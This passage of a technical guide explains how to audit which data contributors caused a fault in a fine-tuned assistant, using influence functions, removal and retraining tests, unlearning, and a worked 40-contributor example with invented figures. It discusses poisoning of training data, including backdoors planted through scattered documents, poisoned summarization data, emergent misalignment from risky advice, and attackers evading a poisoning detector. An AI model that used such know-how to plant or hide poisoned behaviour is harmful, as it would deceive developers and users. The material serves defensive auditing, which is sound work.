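Inconsistency can look like deliberate bias. In the harm ratings that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyzes, less consistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Such an annotator's labels could all appear to err in the same direction when compared with a strict validation set. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened for it in advance. Asking the rater to repeat some comparisons would help distinguish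 inconsistency from bias, because a biased rater, such as one who always prefers longer replies, should make the same choices again.

### From the reward model to the assistant

All of these scores measure effects on the reward model, but the retailer's customers talk to the assistant. If $w_i$ is the weight on label $i$ and $\theta$ are the assistant's parameters, the label's effect on the assistant's behavior $B$ is

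$$\frac{dB}{dw_i}=\nabla_\theta B^\top\;\frac{d\theta}{d\psi}\;\frac{d\psi}{dw_i}$$

The last factor is the label's effect on the reward model, which an influence function estimates. Min and colleagues don't estimate the middle factor, which is how the finished assistant would change if the reward model changed slightly.

That factor depends strongly on how the developer trains the assistant. Most developers add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training reached the ideal solution, the probability of a reply would be

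$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\psi(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one rater's labels raise the reward for padded replies by 0.3, the odds of a padded reply against a plain one rise by 35 percent with $\beta=1$ and twentyfold with $\beta=0.1$. Real training stops short of this solution and learns only from replies the assistant writes, so the effect could be much smaller.

Researchers have begun to trace influence through this stage, mostly by studying proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round of PPO, the model writes a batch of replies, receives rewards for them, and trains on them. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each item in a round by comparing its gradient with the gradient of a stand-in for expected reward. The method was tested on a 2.7-billion-parameter model being trained to write less toxic text. Dropping the items with negative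 scores, about half the data, cut total training time to roughly a quarter. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses a similar gradient product for PPO and warns that its scores also depend on the quality of the validation set.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as the effect of removing an item and replaying the rest of training, including the new data that would result. In a simulated moon landing, some items that looked harmful within one round were helpful over several. On two simulated robots, their estimates had an LDS of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, but these tests covered only two rounds. Including the changes in later data made almost no difference to the scores, though Liu and colleagues caution that this may not hold in other settings.

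Both methods score the items that the model generates during training, not the raters. In both language-model tests, the reward came from an automatic toxicity classifier rather than a reward model trained on people's choices.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the problem by training the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the difference in rewards with

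$$m=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

An influence function can then directly estimate a label's effect on the assistant, and the auditor can measure the assistant's behavior by the probability of a padded reply.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, computed such scores for 5,000 comparisons, leaving out the curvature. They sorted the comparisons into thirds by score and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the third with the least helpful scores raised the loss on test comparisons. Training on the third with the most helpful scores lowered the loss at first and then raised it, while training on the middle third lowered it steadily.

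Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a validation set is an imperfect guide to what people prefer, so the labels that match it most closely can make the model overfit. A developer who kept only the raters with the best scores could therefore train a worse assistant. They also found that the same comparison can help one model and harm another, so the auditor would have to recompute the raters' totals whenever the retailer changed models.

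## Confirming a suspected contributor and reporting the result

A high score, whether for a supplier of text or for a rater, is a reason to test that contributor by removing their data and measuring the behavior again. Removing high-scoring data often doesn't change the behavior as expected. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviors from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, including bold formatting, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples with several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained. Refusal was the only behavior for which this clearly worked better than removing the same number of random examples.

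Rosser and Lee fine-tuned models only on coding problems, and these models still showed every behavior except refusal, though some behaviors were weaker. They suspect that earlier training had already taught most of these behaviors and that fine-tuning only brought them out. If so, no contributor to the fine-tuning data is responsible, and an audit has to be able to reach that conclusion. They also report that removing bold formatting from the training data did not make the model use it less, but a reader of their post says that it did help in a quick replication that changed different data.

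Removal worked much better when one source was responsible. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed 6,000 examples, chosen in several ways, and retrained.

| How they chose the examples | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
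| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 97.3% | 0% |
| Source labels | 100% | 0% |

The last row is the test an auditor would run on a suspected contributor. The second row shows why a random comparison is necessary. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered the rate by 6.6 points, but removing random examples lowered it by 4.8.

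### Planning the audit before seeing the names

The audit has four steps:

1. Write down the behavior measure, the test questions, the scoring methods, the cutoff for suspicion and the smallest effect that matters.
2. Score every contributor with two methods of different kinds.
3. Compare each contributor's total with the totals of random groups of other contributors' examples, matched for number and topic.
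4. Remove each suspect's data, retrain with several seeds and measure the behavior.

The first step prevents the auditor from choosing a method because it gives a convenient answer. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could do this, but an honest auditor can also do it by accident, by trying several methods and remembering the most striking result. If 12 methods each flag an innocent contributor 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag that contributor 46 percent of the time.

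In the second step, one method might compare gradients, and the other might compare activations or involve reading the text. Such methods often give different results, so the auditor should test every contributor that either one flags.

### Comparison groups

A contributor's total means little without knowing what is normal for that amount of text on that subject. In an audit of the kettle fault, almost any text about kitchen appliances may score higher than text about football. The auditor therefore draws $N$ random groups, each with as many examples as the suspect supplied and a similar mix of topics, and counts the number $b$ whose totals are at least as high as the suspect's. The chance of such a high rank, if the suspect's examples were just another random group, is

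$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

The groups should exclude the suspect's examples and any copies of them. They should also come from the same stage of training, because scores from different stages may not be comparable.

Random groups still make contributors look more unusual than they are. One author's examples resemble one another, so their scores tend to be high or low together, while a random group mixes many authors. If single scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two scores from the same author have correlation $\rho$, the total for $n$ examples has standard deviation

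$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}$$

With 500 examples and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 2.4 times the figure for a random group. An innocent vendor that uses the same template for every reply could easily stand out. If there is enough data, the auditor can build the groups from blocks of one author's examples, which preserves some of the correlation.

### Four ways to remove the data

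Retraining from scratch gives the reference answer, but an auditor who can't afford it has three substitutes.

| Way to remove the data | Cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | One full training run per seed | Seed noise |
| Retraining from a late checkpoint | A tenth of a run per seed, if the checkpoint is 90 percent of the way through | Keeps what the model learned from the suspect before the checkpoint |
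| Smaller model on the same mixture | About 1 percent of a run per seed, with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data | May respond differently from the large model |
| Unlearning | Often a few dozen training steps | Removes too little or too much |

Restarting training from a late checkpoint can show that a suspected contributor's later data had an effect, but it can't rule out an effect from their earlier data. If an attacker spread 500 poisoned documents evenly through training, a model restarted from the halfway point would already have trained on 250 of them. Rosser and Lee may have run into this problem. Their main experiments started from a checkpoint already trained on material related to the fine-tuning data. When they repeated two of the tests from an earlier checkpoint, removing the top-scored examples worked somewhat better. But they also trained that model for four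 times as long, so the earlier start may not be the whole reason.

An auditor who uses a smaller model must decide how to shrink the suspect's data. If the auditor keeps a random 1 percent of the corpus, 250 poisoned documents become two or three, and the backdoor will probably disappear regardless of who planted it. Keeping all 250 while shrinking the rest multiplies their share by nearly 100, which would exaggerate an effect that depends on share. An auditor who doesn't know whether the behavior depends on the number of documents or their share should try both. The auditor should also check that the small model shows the behavior at all. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning on 1 percent of the data produced a model that gave usable assistant replies 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the developer's published model.

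Unlearning adjusts the finished model to weaken what it learned from certain examples. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by taking steps that raise the loss on those examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

The mean of nine 1s and one 11 shows the problem with using gradient ascent to measure influence. The model starts at 2, and the correct answer without the 11 is 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, gradient ascent on the 11 moves the model to 1.10, then to 0.11, then to −0.98, and it never settles. The auditor's estimate of the 11's influence would therefore depend on when the auditor stopped. A language model can likewise become worse on a contributor's text than if it had never trained on it.

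In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested gradient ascent on nine models that summarize documents. They poisoned part of the fine-tuning data with summaries that reversed a document's sentiment or added toxic language, false facts or social bias. They used an influence function to select the top fifth of examples, then narrowed the list with automatic checks for these four faults. Finally, they applied up to 50 steps of gradient ascent to the flagged examples, stopping early if the quality of ordinary summaries fell too far.

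With 10 percent of the data poisoned, unlearning restored normal behavior in 85.3 percent of cases on average. Thota and Nilizadeh list 100 percent for retraining without the flagged examples, for all four kinds of poison. That figure looks more like a reference point than a measurement. If an auditor measured influence by unlearning and 15 percent of the effect remained, the estimate would be 15 percent too low.

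The paper claims that unlearning is four to six times more efficient than retraining, but in its own comparison unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. Both approaches also require finding the examples, which took another 14 minutes. Unlearning saved much more time on the larger models, taking about 8 minutes compared with several hours for retraining.

Unlearning may also only hide a behavior, which then returns after a little more training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a way to test for this. Researchers pretrained models without text on biological risks, then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of such text. The models improved on a test of this knowledge but remained noticeably worse than the baseline model. An auditor could fine-tune an unlearned model and a retrained one in the same way and see whether the behavior returns faster in the unlearned model.

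### Rewriting the data answers another question

An auditor who removes a suspected contributor's examples and sees little change may want to alter them instead. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two approaches on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. They also made the same changes to matched random examples, and every run used the same starting model and data order.

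Deleting or doubling data had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting 2.5 percent of the data strongly changed how often the models declined to answer, more than rewriting random examples did. A test on refusing harmful requests gave a similar result. The figures below are safety scores on the HarmBench benchmark, where higher is safer and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

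| Change to the data | Examples that EK-FAC ranked as most supportive of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewriting their responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the scores identify examples worth changing. That may be enough for a developer who wants to improve a model, but it doesn't help to establish responsibility. Rewriting even randomly chosen examples lowered the score by 0.21, so an auditor could make any contributor look influential by rewriting that contributor's examples.

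Adding the data back is a better test to pair with removal. Rosser and Lee added the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal to their coding-only model's training data, and refusals returned. This test can identify a contributor whose data are enough to cause a behavior, even if removing those data changes nothing because someone else supplied similar data.

### An audit of 40 contributors

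Suppose the pretrained model answered the same questions normally, so the kettle fault appeared during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data consist of 24,000 examples from 40 contributors, and the auditor can rerun all of fine-tuning from the pretrained model. The numbers that follow are invented.

Before scoring anyone, the auditor decides to measure the behavior as the percentage of 500 questions naming the kettle that receive nonsense answers. The retailer decides that effects below 5 percentage points don't matter. The auditor plans to score contributors with EK-FAC and with activation similarity, compare each contributor's total with the totals for 999 matched groups, and test anyone with a $p$ of 0.01 or less on either method. With 40 contributors and two methods, chance alone should produce about 0.8 results that meet this cutoff. Three contributors meet it.

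| Contributor | Examples | EK-FAC total | Matched groups: mean (standard deviation) | $p$, EK-FAC | $p$, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review site | 300 | 412 | 120 (60) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Data vendor | 2,400 | 1,450 | 980 (170) | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| Forum | 600 | 330 | 240 (85) | 0.15 | 0.002 |

The vendor has the highest total of all 40 contributors, three and a half times the review site's, but most of that total comes from the number of examples the vendor supplied. The review site is far more unusual compared with its matched groups than the vendor is compared with its own.

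The auditor now fine-tunes the model on all the data with five seeds, then uses the same five seeds again, leaving out each suspect's data in turn. As a control, five more runs leave out 300 random examples about appliances. This takes 25 runs, while testing every contributor would have taken 205, even without controls. The table gives the percentage of nonsense replies in each run. The effect of a set of examples is the mean percentage with all the data minus the mean without that set.

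| Data removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 27 | 34 | 29 | 29 | 30.0 | – | – |
| Review site | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 12.5 to 31.5 |
| Data vendor | 30 | 28 | 33 | 27 | 31 | 29.8 | 0.2 | −2.7 to 3.1 |
| Forum | 22 | 27 | 25 | 30 | 21 | 25.0 | 5.0 | −3.9 to 13.9 |
| Random appliance examples | 30 | 28 | 33 | 29 | 27 | 29.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 to 2.6 |

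For the review site, the differences between runs with the same seed are 23, 16, 28, 17 and 26. Their mean $\bar d$ is 22.0 and their standard deviation $s$ is 5.34, so the interval is

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt5}=22.0\pm3.96\times\frac{5.34}{2.24}=22.0\pm9.5$$

For one suspect and five pairs of runs, the multiplier $t$ would be 2.78. The larger value accounts for testing three suspects, and with it all three intervals should contain the true effects at least 95 percent of the time.

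The review site's whole interval lies above 5 points, and removing the same number of random appliance examples had almost no effect, so the auditor can report that the site's data caused most of the fault. But 8 percent of replies are still nonsense without that data, so a sensible next test would remove the site and the forum together.

The vendor's whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, so the auditor can conclude that the vendor had no effect large enough to matter to the retailer, but only after checking that no other contributor supplied copies of the vendor's examples. Such copies could have kept the fault in place. If the vendor used one template for all its replies, that would explain the suspicious score.

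The forum's interval includes both zero and effects well above 5 points, so the auditor can neither blame the forum nor clear it. With 15 seeds instead of five, the interval would extend about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. If the estimate were still 5.0, the auditor would know that the forum had some effect but not whether it exceeded the retailer's limit. The auditor should decide in advance when to add seeds and record this in the plan, because adding them until a result looks significant will eventually lead to blaming an innocent contributor.

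### Tools and access

Two open-source libraries from 2026 can do the scoring. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one in *dattri-LLM*. It records gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code, and in their tests it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. On four high-end GPUs, it ran EK-FAC with compressed gradients on a 110-billion-parameter model at 5.6 sequences per second. At that speed, scoring the 24,000 examples in the invented audit would take about 70 minutes, but scoring 260 million pretraining documents would take a year and a half.

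Liu and colleagues checked accuracy only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, by removing one sequence at a time and rerunning the training. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects of removal, and MAGIC's had 0.833. Each training run used only 512 short sequences over 16 steps, so this was a much easier test than a full fine-tuning run.

*Bergson* recommends using the method closest to MAGIC's full differentiation that the auditor's resources allow. It compares four methods using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, and the LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. SOURCE is a compromise that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. In a removal test on a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the 10 percent of tokens that MAGIC ranked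 as most helpful for biosecurity questions raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

Bergson also helps when the fault can be recognized only by reading the replies. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt and has a language model rate how strongly each one shows the behavior. Bergson then combines the replies' gradients according to those ratings, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a single faulty reply as the query.

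An outside auditor can use these tools only with the developer's cooperation:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Gradients, activations and unlearning |
| Checkpoints with the optimizer's saved state | TracIn, SOURCE, AdamW-influence and late restarts |
| Training data, data order and training code | Retraining, MAGIC and exact replays |
| Source labels | Contributor totals and removal of one contributor's data |

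Developers of open-weight models often publish only the final weights, so an auditor can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to fine-tuning the auditor does. Without any training data, an auditor may detect a fault but can't name a contributor. For example, Thota and Nilizadeh identified poisoned summarization models by making small edits to the opening sentences of documents and counting how often the summaries then left those sentences out.

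The auditor should also check that the records belong to the model. For example, the auditor can replay a few hundred steps from a saved checkpoint, using the supplied data and order, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer won't release the data, the auditor can run the audit on the developer's computers, but should keep the test questions private until scoring begins.

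Scores can be manipulated. When Thota and Nilizadeh simulated attackers who knew how the detector worked, the share of poisoned examples it found fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent. The auditor should therefore compute the scores independently instead of accepting the developer's, and base any finding on removal tests.

### What a report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the audit from the report, or at least see which choices could have changed the result. It should state:

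- the behavior measure, the test questions and the exact model
- how the auditor assigned examples to contributors, linked accounts and handled duplicates
- the plan, its date and any later departures from it
- both scoring methods, every contributor's result and how the auditor built the comparison groups
- how the auditor removed the data, what replaced them if anything did, and the result for every seed
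- each effect with its interval, including those of cleared and unresolved suspects
- what the auditor could not obtain or test, such as earlier checkpoints or joint removals
- the smallest effect that the audit could have detected.

The last item tells the reader how much a negative result is worth. For $n$ pairs of runs whose differences have standard deviation $s$, a rough formula for the smallest effect that the audit would detect 80 percent of the time is

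$$\delta_{\min}\approx(t+t')\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $t$ is the multiplier from the interval and $t'$ is 0.94 for five pairs. For the vendor, whose differences had a standard deviation of 1.64 points, the smallest detectable effect was about 3.6 points. For the forum, whose differences had a standard deviation of 5.05 points, it was about 11 points, so five pairs of runs would usually have missed an effect of 5 points, the retailer's limit.
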